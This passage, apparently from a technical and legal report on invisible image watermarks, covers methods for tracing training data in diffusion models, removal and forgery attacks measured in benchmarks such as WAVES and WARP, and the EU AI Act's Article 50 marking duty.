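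The decoder found the aeroplane pattern mostly in pictures of aeroplanes, far more often than chance would explain. No training picture contained the other 127 patterns, so they served as a control, and none was strongly linked to any subject. The method also worked on a collection with 100 kinds of subject, where only 1% of the pictures were marked.

The signal was much weaker when the researchers marked only a fifth of the aeroplanes, although the marked pictures made up 2% of the whole collection. The proportion of similar pictures that are marked therefore seems to matter more than the proportion of the whole dataset. For the illustrator, 160 unmarked pictures of foxes in the training set could weaken the signal more than thousands of unmarked pictures of cars.

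Cui, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *DiffusionShield*, measured how consistent a mark is from picture to picture. If $W_i$ is the change made to picture $i$ and there are $n$ pictures, its "pattern uniformity" is

$$Z=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert\frac{W_i}{\lVert W_i\rVert}-\overline{W}\right\rVert$$

where $\overline{W}$ is the average of the scaled changes. A mark that is the same in every picture scores 1. A traditional watermark that scored 0.06 was almost unreadable in the new model's pictures, with a bit accuracy of 58%. This agrees with the surrogate experiments, in which a mark had to push the model in the same direction every time.

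DiffusionShield divides a picture into small blocks and adds one of four faint patterns to each. Each block carries two bits, so a 32 by 32 pixel picture with 4 by 4 pixel blocks can carry 128 bits. An owner uses the same arrangement of patterns on all their pictures, and a new owner only needs a different arrangement of the same four.

Cui and colleagues also argue that a model learns such a mark early. The mark appears in every picture, so it influences training steadily, while any one feature of the subjects, such as a fox's tail, appears in only some of them. They prove this for two simplified models, not for a real diffusion model.

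Small models were trained from scratch on collections in which one kind of subject was marked. When the mark changed brightness by at most 4 levels out of 255, the models reproduced nearly all the mark's bits, whether the marked pictures made up 10% or 1% of the collection. With a limit of one level, the mark still worked at 10%, but bit accuracy fell to chance at 1%. Fine-tuning is a harder test because it changes a model less than training from scratch. After Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on Pokémon drawings with an adapted version of the mark, bit accuracy was 92.88%.

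### A slight warp

DIAGNOSIS doesn't add a pattern. It bends the picture slightly, as if somebody had printed it on rubber and stretched the rubber unevenly. The bends are the same for every picture. The owner trains a classifier to recognise them, asks the suspect model for 50 pictures and counts how many the classifier flags. If it flags a share $\alpha$ of them, and $\beta$ is its score on unmarked originals, the test accuses the model when

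$$\sqrt{49}\,(\alpha-\beta-0.05)>1.68\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\beta=0$, seven flagged pictures out of 50 are enough.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion in nine set-ups, each with 20 models trained on marked pictures and 20 clean models. The test classified every model correctly. On average, the classifier flagged 91.2% of the pictures from the marked models and 5.1% of those from the clean ones. A clean model with that average rate would get seven flags, enough for an accusation, about 1.3% of the time, so testing a hundred clean models would lead to about one false accusation on average.

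One set-up is close to the illustrator's situation, because it used DreamBooth and only five pictures of a dog. These were too few to train the classifier, so the researchers trained it on 5,180 other dog pictures. An illustrator could do the same with public pictures of foxes.

The researchers also measured what happens when only some of the training pictures are marked, this time with Pokémon drawings.

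| Share of training pictures marked | Share of new pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 2% |

If the mark's strength were proportional to the share of marked pictures, the second and third figures would be about 48% and 19%. The actual figures are lower, so mixing in unmarked pictures weakens the mark somewhat more than proportionally. At a 20% share the test succeeds with exactly seven pictures, and at 10% it fails. In a separate test on bird photographs, the method identified every model when a quarter of the pictures were marked. The marked and unmarked pictures in that test showed different species, which probably helped.

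Marking the captions as well makes the method far more sensitive. The owner adds a nonsense word, "tq", to the captions of the warped pictures and later uses it in the test prompts. With only 2% of the pictures marked, the classifier flagged 92% of the new pictures. But this works only if the imitator copies the captions along with the pictures, and many people write their own.

### HMARK's changes of meaning

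*HMARK*, from December 2025, makes changes that people could describe in words, such as making a face look slightly older or altering its make-up. It relies on the denoising network's innermost layer. The network shrinks its input to a small grid, with many numbers at each position, and then expands it again. Researchers call the values in this grid the h-space, or semantic latent space, because moving them in one direction tends to change every picture in a similar way.

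An encoder turns the payload into a shift $\Delta_h$ and adds it to the grid at the last step of denoising. A separate decoder looks only at the finished pixels. It estimates whether there is a mark and reads the bits. For a picture $x$, the marked version is roughly

$$x^{wm}\approx x+B(x)\,\Delta_h$$

where $B(x)$ describes how a shift in h-space changes the pixels of that particular picture. Two faces with the same payload have different pixel changes, but the shift behind them is the same. The average marked face therefore differs from the average unmarked one, and a model that learns what the marked faces have in common should learn the difference. DiffusionShield's marks are uniform in their pixels, whereas these are uniform in their meaning.

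The researchers trained the encoder and decoder on 100,000 generated faces, then put one 8-bit payload into 10,000 other faces. They used LoRA to fine-tune a second model, which already generated celebrity faces, on these marked pictures alone. They tested 100 pictures from the fine-tuned model and 100 from the original model, both unedited and after six kinds of mild editing.

The 98.57% detection accuracy is an average over those seven conditions. The detector found the mark in all of the fine-tuned model's pictures and wrongly flagged about 3% of the original model's. It read 95.07% of the bits correctly. With ordinary fine-tuning instead of LoRA, detection accuracy was about the same, but the detector read only 87.4% of the bits correctly. Recipe, the earlier method whose mark did not survive Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, did no better than guessing here.

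As a control, which several experiments described earlier lacked, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same faces without the mark. The detector flagged 6.07% of this model's pictures. The rate was 4% for unedited pictures and 14% for resized ones. Fine-tuning by itself may therefore cause some false alarms, but it can't explain a detection rate of 100%.

The decoder in *Protect-Your-IP* needs the same control. It learns from generated pictures that should contain the mark and from real photographs that should not, so it could have the same flaw as the 2020 surrogate extractor.

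In the control, only 30.27% of the payload bits matched in unmarked pictures, whereas guessing would give 50%. The decoder must therefore lean towards certain bits, most of which were wrong for the payload in the test. The researchers take the low match as confirmation that the detector finds no valid payload in unmarked pictures, but the same pictures would have matched about 70% of a payload with every bit flipped. The experiment should be repeated with many payloads before anybody relies on the bits to identify an owner.

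Eight bits allow only 256 payloads, too few to give each of the world's illustrators a different one. Accuracy was 93.73% with 16 bits but fell to 68.70% with 32. The researchers say an error-correcting code brings accuracy back above 90%.

The results may not apply to the foxes. The mark worked as well with 1,000 marked pictures, the smallest set tested, as with 10,000, but even 1,000 is 25 times what the illustrator has. Every training picture was marked, and all of them were faces, which can be changed in age and make-up. It is unclear what changes would replace these in a watercolour. The second model worked directly on pixels, and the researchers acknowledge that the watermark may need additional training for latent diffusion models, which most imitators would use.

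### The benchmark with ten pictures

*Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2025) used much more realistic training sets of just ten pictures each to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4. It tested DIAGNOSIS, DiffusionShield and two other methods, SIREN and WatermarkDM, on celebrity faces, Pokémon drawings and paintings from WikiArt.

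They fine-tuned the model in four ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, DreamBooth and textual inversion. Textual inversion learns a new word for the style or subject and leaves the image-generating network unchanged. The table gives the detection scores for the paintings with three of these methods, with the part of the model that processes prompts left unchanged. The last column is the FID, which measures how far the generated pictures as a group differ from a reference set, so lower is better.

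| Watermark | LoRA | DreamBooth | Textual inversion | FID with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 312.6 |
| DiffusionShield | 97.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 307.6 |
| DIAGNOSIS | 82.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 308.6 |
| WatermarkDM | 71.3% | 51.3% | 91.5% | 352.1 |
| SIREN | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% | 325.0 |

The columns show different kinds of score. DiffusionShield's score is bit accuracy. The DIAGNOSIS figures appear to be the share of pictures flagged, so 30% is well above the seven in 50 (14%) that its own test requires. The benchmark treats SIREN's scores as random guessing, but they were above 50% in nearly every test, which could also reflect a faint trace of the mark or a bias in the detector.

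A score for models fine-tuned on unmarked pictures would help settle this, but the benchmark doesn't report one. The omission also casts doubt on DiffusionShield's winning score. Textual inversion only learns a new word, so it is hard to see how it could teach a model an exact grid of faint patterns. DiffusionShield's scores hardly changed when the researchers mixed marked faces with unmarked ones, whereas those for DIAGNOSIS went up and down without a clear trend. The benchmark's own method for removing watermarks reduced WatermarkDM's score to about chance but left DiffusionShield's above 98%, although the paper claims complete removal. DiffusionShield may be that robust, but a decoder that returned the owner's message for any generated picture would produce the same results.

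The loss of image quality depended heavily on the subject. For the paintings, two of the watermarks gave a slightly better FID than no watermark, which suggests that the smaller differences are noise. For the Pokémon drawings, LoRA's FID worsened from 159 to between 192 and 278, and full fine-tuning's from 127 to between 201 and 304. An illustrator may not mind if an imitator gets worse pictures, but a publisher who has paid for a licence to train on the illustrator's work would get them too.

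### Hiding a small object

A newer method has the imitator's model draw something that people could find if they knew where to look. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FeatMark*, argue that very faint marks are too easy to destroy. Their software makes a private copy of each picture and adds a small detail that suits the scene, such as a pale emblem among leaves. The artist doesn't publish this copy. The software instead makes an invisible change $\delta$ to the original $x$, mainly by reducing

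$$\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x^{wm})\rVert^2$$

where $x^{wm}$ is the private copy and $E$ is an encoder of the kind that image generators use. To a person, the published picture looks like the original. To the encoder it resembles the copy with the emblem, so a model trained on it should learn to draw emblems.

On WikiArt, the FID of the imitations rose from 306 to 322, a small loss of quality compared with Glaze, which deliberately raised the FID to 411. The choice of encoder may be a weak point, because a generator that uses a very different one might not pick up the emblem. Li and colleagues add a second term to the formula to reduce this problem.

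### What a positive test shows

With good controls, a positive test is strong evidence that a model, or an earlier model it was built from, was trained on pictures with the artist's mark. The artist should generate the test pictures by sending new prompts to the model. A single picture found online is weaker evidence, because somebody may have made it by editing one of the originals, and the mark could have survived the editing.

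The test can't show which of the 40 foxes the imitator used, because they all have the same mark. Giving every picture its own mark would remove the repetition the model learns from. A compromise is to use one mark for each series. Ditria and Drummond put different marks on five kinds of subject, each making up 1% of the collection, and found each mark mainly in new pictures of the matching subject. An illustrator might learn this way that somebody had trained on the foxes but not on the owls.

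The test also doesn't show that anyone broke the law, since the imitator may have had a licence. As with the Getty marks, a court would still have to compare a new picture with the old ones to decide whether it copies any of them, and copyright generally doesn't protect a style. The mark is most useful against an imitator who denies having used the pictures.

### Pictures posted before marking

A mark protects only the copies that contain it. If the illustrator starts marking pictures today, files downloaded last year stay unmarked, and any model trained on them won't carry the mark. Replacing the old files at the same web addresses would help only with later downloads, for example by developers who work from a list of addresses such as LAION-5B.

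The old pictures also weaken the protection of the new ones. Suppose the illustrator has already posted 360 unmarked pictures of foxes and now adds 40 marked ones. If an imitator trains on all 400, 10% of the training set is marked. At that percentage, the classifier in the Pokémon experiment flagged six of 50 pictures, one too few for the test to succeed.

Tests for whether a particular unmarked picture was in a model's training data are much less reliable. Wang and colleagues cite one that was right only 66.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even with access to the model's internals.

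## Removed and forged watermarks

The illustrator's mark is useful only if the copier leaves it alone. A thief who suspects a picture has an invisible mark may try to remove it, and someone with a different motive may forge the mark on another picture.

### Two meanings of "surrogate-model attack"

In the rib-removal experiments, the surrogate model imitated the service, and the competitor might not have known about the watermark. Researchers also use the term "surrogate-model attack" for attacks that imitate the watermark system itself. The attacker trains a surrogate of the real encoder or detector and uses it to find changes that may also work against the real one.

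Cao and colleagues describe DiffForge, an attack that trains a diffusion model on a service's marked pictures and then uses it to add the mark to other pictures. Radioactive watermarks carry a similar risk even when nobody intends a forgery. If a rival's model learns Alice's mark, its new pictures contain a mark that she never put there, and her detector may attribute them to her service, or to Bob if the model learned the mark from his pictures.

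### Levels of access

Most attackers have access only to published pictures. According to Cao and colleagues, the UnMarker attack needs nothing else and has defeated both post-hoc and in-generation marks. Many other attacks use an image generator similar to the provider's, which is easy to get because anyone can download Stable Diffusion.

Some attackers can also query the detector. They learn much less from a detector that returns only "marked" or "not marked" than from one that returns a score or the payload.

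An attacker learns more from marked and unmarked versions of the same picture, since the difference between them is the mark. Users of an image generator normally see only the marked version, but a company that buys watermarking as a service has both, because it supplies the unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues warn that such pairs make attacks much easier, especially on post-hoc systems like SynthID.

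An attacker who has the model has the most power. Someone who runs their own copy of a generator may be able to switch the watermark off, and someone with the detector's weights can test as many altered images as they like. Gowal and colleagues consider removal so easy in this case that they would worry more about forgery.

### What WAVES measured

*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the first large comparison of these attacks, tested 26 of them on Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, using three image datasets. It fixed the false positive rate at 0.1%, because a detector can score well when averaged over all thresholds and still miss most watermarks at a strict one.

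The attacks were of three types. Distortions are ordinary edits, such as compression. Regeneration redraws the picture with another generative model. Adversarial attacks, some of which use a surrogate detector, make small changes calculated to cause detection errors.

Detection rate alone is a poor measure of an attack, since anyone can destroy a watermark by painting the picture black. An and colleagues therefore plotted detection against the loss of image quality, calculated from eight measures. On their scale, about a tenth of the attacked pictures lost less than 0.1 and about a tenth lost more than 0.9. The researchers ranked attacks mainly by the quality loss needed to bring detection down to 95% and then to 70%.

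The table gives average detection rates over all the strengths tested.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Average loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% | 0.26–0.28 |
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 0.62–0.65 |
| Blurring | 56.3% | 0.0% | 41.4% | 1.20–1.22 |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.30–0.33 |
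| Surrogate detector trained on marked and unmarked pictures | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.10–0.15 |

Blurring hid many of the marks but damaged the pictures so much that few people would want to steal them. Regeneration, which redraws a picture with another model, did far less damage and reduced detection of Stable Signature to 0.1%, the same as the false positive rate. Stable Signature's mark comes from the provider's decoder, so redrawing the picture with a different decoder removes it.

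StegaStamp withstood regeneration much better. Its mark is also easier to see, as Google's study found. All three marks were weak against rotation. Rotation rates as a serious loss of quality on the scale because the pixels no longer line up with the original, although a slightly tilted photograph is still usable.

The surrogate detectors worked only against Tree-Ring. They learned to recognise pictures carrying the other two marks, but probably relied on different features from the real detectors. When the researchers used ordinary photographs as the unmarked examples, the attack failed even on Tree-Ring, apparently because the surrogate had learned to tell photographs from generated pictures.

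The researchers could not forge a mark with any of the surrogates. When they tried to make one account's pictures look like another's, the detector often picked a third account. Identification became less reliable as the number of accounts grew from 100 to a million.

### Newer tests and successful forgeries

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, September 2026) is a much larger comparison, testing 32 watermarks against 34 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.01%. No watermark survived every attack. Many failed when the picture was at an odd angle, and regeneration by newer models was especially destructive to post-hoc marks. Gaussian Shading held up much better.

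Regeneration erased Stable Signature, an in-generation mark, in WAVES, so Abud and colleagues' conclusion that only in-generation marks reliably survive regeneration is too broad. The advantage probably belongs to some marks in the starting noise, which influence the whole layout of a picture. The benchmark also calculates its false positive rate from the coin-flip assumption, so the true rate may be higher for some detectors.

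The researchers also put a second watermark over the first. Most post-hoc marks were fairly resistant to a second mark of a different kind, but one of the same kind usually erased them. Marks that depend on a key could survive if the second mark used a different key.

A watermark that survives general attacks may still fail against an attack designed for it. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) tested attacks published by Müller and colleagues in 2025, which need only one marked picture and a similar generator. It reports the AUC, the chance that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the removal attack, the AUC was below 0.1 for Gaussian Shading and three other marks. After the forgery attack, it was nearly 1, so the detector accepted the forgeries as marked pictures.

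An AUC below 0.1 means that the attacked images usually scored lower than images that had never been watermarked. A provider might therefore be able to treat an unusually low score as a sign of tampering, at least until attackers adapted.

*SemBind* (2026) reports that Tree-Ring's detector accepted every forged picture in a similar test. The forgery changed the pictures noticeably. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio was 21 to 23 decibels, so they had at least 35 times the squared pixel error caused by the 32-bit latent watermark in *BiSLW*. But a forger who wants to discredit a photograph may not mind making it look worse.

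### What this means for copyright

If Carol removes the mark from Bob's picture of a castle, Alice's detector no longer finds his payload, and Carol can deny that the picture came from Alice's service. But her picture still looks like Bob's, so if he has dated records or the original file, he can compare the two, as the owner of an unmarked photograph would. Removal is a bigger problem for an agency that finds copies by scanning the web for its mark, because it may never find the stolen picture.

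In the United States, removing a mark that identifies the copyright owner might also violate section 1202, but intent is harder to prove when the mark is invisible, because Carol can say she never knew it was there.

Forgery can harm people who have copied nothing. Trudy could put Bob's mark on an infringing picture, and Alice might then close his account or give his name to the copyright owner. The low false positive rates Alice calculated for her payloads don't protect Bob, because they cover only accidental matches. Forgery also gives guilty customers an excuse. If Alice traces a picture to Trudy, Trudy can say that somebody copied the mark from one of her other pictures, and Alice can't disprove this from the payload alone.

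A forger can also make a real photograph look AI-generated, which would help a thief to dispute its copyright. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call this a "reversal" attack, a term that also covers making generated pictures look real. Such an attack doesn't always require a forged mark. In an example from the report that The Decoder describes, somebody makes a tiny change to a real photograph with an AI tool. The tool correctly signs the file as "AI-modified", but a platform labels the whole picture "AI-generated".

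A wrong result doesn't always mean that someone attacked the watermark. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers when it used Google's Gemini chatbot to check the same doctored White House picture for SynthID. Schenk (2026) found in *Warning* that Gemini could mix up results within a single chat. In October Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. These cases aren't evidence of forgery. Someone could use the original camera file to rebut a false result, just as they could a forged mark.

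### Training against attacks

Developers usually train a watermark to survive random edits. In adversarial training, they instead look for the small change that would do the most harm and train the encoder $f$ and detector $g$ to withstand it:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),+1\big)+\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell\big(g(x+\delta),-1\big)\right]$$

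Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $\rho$ limits its size. The first term penalises the networks if the change hides a real mark, and the second penalises them if the change makes an unmarked picture look marked.

Finding the worst change is difficult, and regeneration often changes a picture by more than $\rho$. Gowal and colleagues describe the problem as largely unsolved. Protecting a watermark against many attacks at once makes it either perform worse or become more visible. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale without access to Google's networks.

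Invisible watermarks may also have a more basic limit. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* cites a proof that regeneration can remove them from a picture's pixels. StegaStamp's success in WAVES doesn't contradict the proof, because its mark is sometimes visible.

### Keys and marks tied to content

A secret key can stop outsiders from reading a payload or creating a new one, but it doesn't stop them from copying an existing mark without understanding it. Cao and colleagues credit *Gaussian Shading++* with preventing forgery because it adds a digital signature to the account number. But a copied mark would include that signature, which would still be valid because it covers the account number and not the picture.

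To detect copied marks, several newer designs make the mark depend on what is in the picture. SEAL computes part of the mark from a caption. If a forger copies the mark from a picture of a castle to a photograph of a politician, the detector finds that the mark and the picture don't match. *IRIS* (2026) derives the link between mark and picture from the finished picture, so the provider doesn't have to keep a record of each picture. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) combines the account number with a fingerprint of the image. Google trains SynthID so that a mark taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another.

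When a watermark is tied to a picture's content, the designer has to decide how closely the content must match for the mark to be valid. If the mark depends on fine details, a harmless crop may invalidate it. If it depends only on a general description, such as "a politician at a desk", a forger can copy it to another picture that fits the description. Tying the mark to the content also doesn't make it harder to remove, and *PGID* (2026) notes that earlier designs of this kind were still open to removal.

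### Query limits, records and other evidence

Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. The company can also limit how many pictures each user may check, as Google does by requiring an account and banning bulk checks. This slows down people who use the detector to test an attack. But query limits would not affect 14 of the 16 attacks in Cao and colleagues' summary, because those attacks don't require access to the detector.

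A provider can also check whether Bob's account ever generated anything like the suspicious picture, but similarity searches are also vulnerable to attack. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* cites attacks that evaded image-matching systems, including Apple's NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, or produced false matches in them.

Young and colleagues prefer to use a watermark as a soft binding that leads to signed Content Credentials. If a forger copied the watermark to another picture, software would find the credentials of the original picture. If those credentials include a thumbnail, anyone can see the mismatch.

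This works only if the signed record is trustworthy. Young and colleagues say an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence evidence, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing. They recommend secure hardware inside the camera. Without it, someone could remove the marks from a generated picture and give it false camera credentials.

### Are imperfect marks still useful?

The strongest argument for imperfect watermarks is that most people who copy a picture don't try to remove them. In July 2026 a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID mark in it. The mark had survived screenshots and reposts on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile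 deepfake*. Better-protected marks might help in harder cases.

A photo agency can benefit from a watermark even if the most determined pirates can remove it. Suppose its photographs appear on 1,000 websites without permission, and 900 of the copiers haven't removed the invisible watermark. If the detector finds 95% of those marks, the agency can trace 855 copies and send each website an invoice. Perfect security would let it trace at most 145 more.

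The argument against relying on such marks is that those 145 may include the copies that matter most. A pirate who sells thousands of posters has more reason to remove a mark than a travel blogger does. The number of copies is also a poor guide to the effect of political fakes, because one picture can reach millions of people. If people come to expect marks in fakes, they may find a fake without one more believable.

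Young and colleagues worry about this kind of overreliance. They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and that weaker signals be available to forensic investigators. Young told Microsoft that the challenge is to show people the most reliable indicators and back them up with other methods when necessary. Public tools that followed the recommendation strictly might not show a watermark without a signed record. The McConnell picture suggests that this would sometimes withhold useful evidence.

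The two sides disagree less if the standard of proof depends on the action taken in response to a match. A watermark match is enough reason for an agency to check its licence records, or for an editor to look into a picture before publishing it. It is not enough to close Bob's account, because a mistake would harm him and a forger may have targeted him.

The balance would change if removal became effortless, as it has for visible marks. If popular apps regenerated every picture people shared, many invisible marks could disappear without anybody trying to remove them.

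## A legal duty to mark: Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Google and OpenAI began putting invisible marks in their pictures by choice. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires companies that offer image generators in the EU to mark the generated images. Lawmakers mainly wanted to reduce deception and fraud, so the required mark doesn't necessarily contain the information a copyright owner needs.

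### Who has to mark, and from when

*Article 50*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as anyone who develops such a system, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. This includes foreign companies, providers of free services, and companies that retrain somebody else's generator and offer the result as their own. If the imitator of the fox watercolours opened a website for generating fox pictures, they would have to mark the pictures, whether or not the training infringed the illustrator's copyright.

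Software must be able to read the mark, so a visible label is not enough. The provider must also make a detector available to the people who may see the pictures.

According to the guidelines, new systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that providers of systems on the market before then had until 2 December 2026.

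People who use a generator professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. The Commission interprets "deepfake" to include realistic pictures of people who don't exist. Private users and people who only share a picture somebody else generated are exempt, so Liu would not have broken Article 50 by reposting Li's portrait in Europe without a label.

### The standard, the exceptions and the fines

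The provider's marks and detectors must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as current technology makes this feasible at a reasonable cost. In the European Commission's interpretation, a reliable solution accurately identifies unaltered pictures of every kind the generator makes. A robust one still works after ordinary edits and deliberate attacks. An effective one lets people distinguish the provider's generated pictures from others, and an interoperable one works across different companies' systems.

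No known watermark survives every attack, so providers could not comply if the duty went beyond what is feasible. The standard sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum false positive rate.

The law has three exceptions. Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the original, or material that the law authorises for investigating crimes. The guidelines list minor cropping, colour correction, red-eye removal and face blurring as edits that need no mark. Removing or inserting objects does require a mark if it changes the picture's meaning.

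Removing a lamp post from a harbour photograph may therefore not need a mark, although Google's tools add one anyway. A provider might even argue that its editor doesn't have to mark a Getty preview after erasing the banner, because the photograph still shows the same scene.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a large company the higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Article 50 gives an artist no right to compensation.

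### Two layers of marking

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical details. Its final version came out in June 2026, and the European Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have since confirmed that companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities may assess them separately.

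Signatories must normally mark pictures in two ways. The first is signed metadata stating that AI generated or altered the picture, with a timestamp where possible. The Code doesn't specify a standard, but IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA's, the basis of Content Credentials, meets the criteria. The second is an invisible watermark, which can be added during or after generation. A single method is enough if the product keeps its output inside a closed environment, such as a car's navigation system, or if the company can prove that the method works at least as well as the two together.

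As an optional third layer, a provider may store fingerprints or logs of its output, but these are not sufficient on their own. Users must control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the data. The Code also creates no general commitment to store prompts. Alice could therefore comply without keeping the records she would need to connect a fake photograph with Trudy.

### A detector that outsiders can use

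Signatories must provide a free detector. It can be software, an online service or a public specification that lets others build one. The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the pictures. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of checks if their detector is expensive to run.

Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get unlimited free checks. Photographers and other copyright owners are not on that list, even though the European Commission names rightsholders among those the marking duty should benefit. Getty might qualify as a media organisation, but an illustrator who wants to scan thousands of suspicious pictures probably would not.

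If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise old marks. If the company closes, it must give the detector to the authorities. These rules matter for copyright because a dispute may begin years after somebody generated the picture.

Different companies' detectors must also work together by 2 February 2027. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest that companies could do this by agreeing on a standard method for sending a picture to the right detectors, sharing one detector, or adding a public signpost that identifies which detector to use. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's system in turn.

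The Code requires companies to test their marks on compressed, cropped, rotated, printed and scanned pictures, and against attempts to remove or copy the marks. Until the authorities endorse common benchmarks, companies can use their own, which may make their marks look better than they are.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The European Commission (2026) now lists 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the section on professional users, with some organisations on both lists. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs have signed as providers, and Getty Images has signed both sections. Midjourney, Stability AI, Adobe and xAI are not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to them.

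### Removing a mark

Article 50 doesn't forbid the public to remove marks. The Code deals with removal mainly through promises by its signatories, who must try to keep existing metadata when somebody uploads a picture for editing. Their terms must also forbid users to intentionally remove or tamper with metadata. Developers of open-source systems only have to recommend this in their documentation.

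Signatories also may not offer or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat the machine-readable marks on generated pictures. This rule would not cover a tool for erasing Getty's banner, because the banner is a visible mark on a photograph.

The EU has a separate copyright rule, similar to section 1202 in the United States, against removing electronic information that identifies a work or its owner. A mark that discloses only the use of AI does not identify the work or its owner.

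Platforms, which often discard metadata, are the biggest gap. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks, but Article 50 doesn't require it.

### What the duty adds to a copyright claim

A compliant mark supports only the claim that a picture is AI-generated. It doesn't have to identify the owner or the account, and the provider doesn't have to keep a full history of the picture. Signatories are encouraged, but not required, to name the system and the company in the metadata.

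The mark also contains no information about the generator's training data. A different part of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary doesn't have to list individual pictures. The watermark doesn't have to be radioactive either, so a provider can comply with one that leaves no detectable trace in a competitor's model trained on the provider's pictures.

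The European Commission explains that a labelled picture may still infringe copyright or a trade mark, and that the label should not influence the decision on whether it does. If a generator put a clear Getty banner on a picture today, the picture could still infringe Getty's trade mark, even with perfect metadata.

The duty can still help disprove a false claim of authorship. If Carol sells Bob's castle as her own drawing, a buyer can run the detector and find that software generated it. Under the Code, the buyer can also download a signed result that contains the time and a hash of the file. This would make it harder for Carol to argue later that the buyer had checked a different picture or altered the result. But the result wouldn't show that Bob made the picture.

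### Generators that people run themselves

Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but the European Commission distinguishes a system from a bare model. A developer who publishes only a generator's weights has no duty to mark, although the Commission encourages marking. A company that builds an app around those weights must mark the output.

People who run a generator on their own computers can often switch off the marking software. Putting the mark in the decoder, as Stable Signature does, makes this harder, but a user can replace the decoder with an unmarked one. Signed metadata is also less trustworthy on a home computer, because the software needs a secret key to sign it, and a user who extracts the key could sign false metadata. The Code accepts that providers can't always protect keys on users' computers.

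The duty therefore falls mostly on companies with a reputation to protect, while someone who wants to deceive people can choose an open model.

Lawmakers could require developers to release models with marking switched on. This would mark images from users who never change the settings, and adding a mark like Stable Signature's takes little computing. But the developer would also have to maintain a detector for years, which is a burden for a small research group. The rule also couldn't change copies people have already downloaded. It seems reasonable for large developers, provided nobody expects it to stop determined users.

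### Account numbers and privacy

Gaussian Shading can give each customer's pictures a different payload. Article 50 doesn't require this, and the European Commission's guidance discourages it. The marking duty concerns how a picture was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection. An account number in the payload would probably count as personal data, because the provider can connect it with a customer. A provider would need a separate legal basis under data protection law to trace infringers by account number.

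Putting an account number in the watermark raises a privacy objection. If a dissident generates an anonymous cartoon of a president, the government can order the provider to identify the customer behind the number. A leak of the provider's register could expose many other customers too.

Supporters of account numbers could reply that outsiders cannot interpret the number and that courts could restrict access to serious cases. Without the number, Alice may be unable to help the victim of one of Trudy's fakes. This is a better argument for tracing deepfakes than for protecting copyright, because the person who copies a picture is often not the customer who generated it. An account number in Li's picture would have identified Li, who generated it, rather than Liu, who copied it.

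During the drafting of the Code, the human rights organisation WITNESS proposed a compromise in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026). It recommended making information about tools, models and edits compulsory, while protecting by default any information that leads back to individuals. The final Code leaves most of the information about tools, models and edits optional too.

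Users who want credit can still ask for their names in the metadata. Bontcheva and colleagues recommend keeping such information separate from the AI disclosure. This lets somebody like Li tell people who made the picture, without forcing the dissident to reveal their identity.

### China and California

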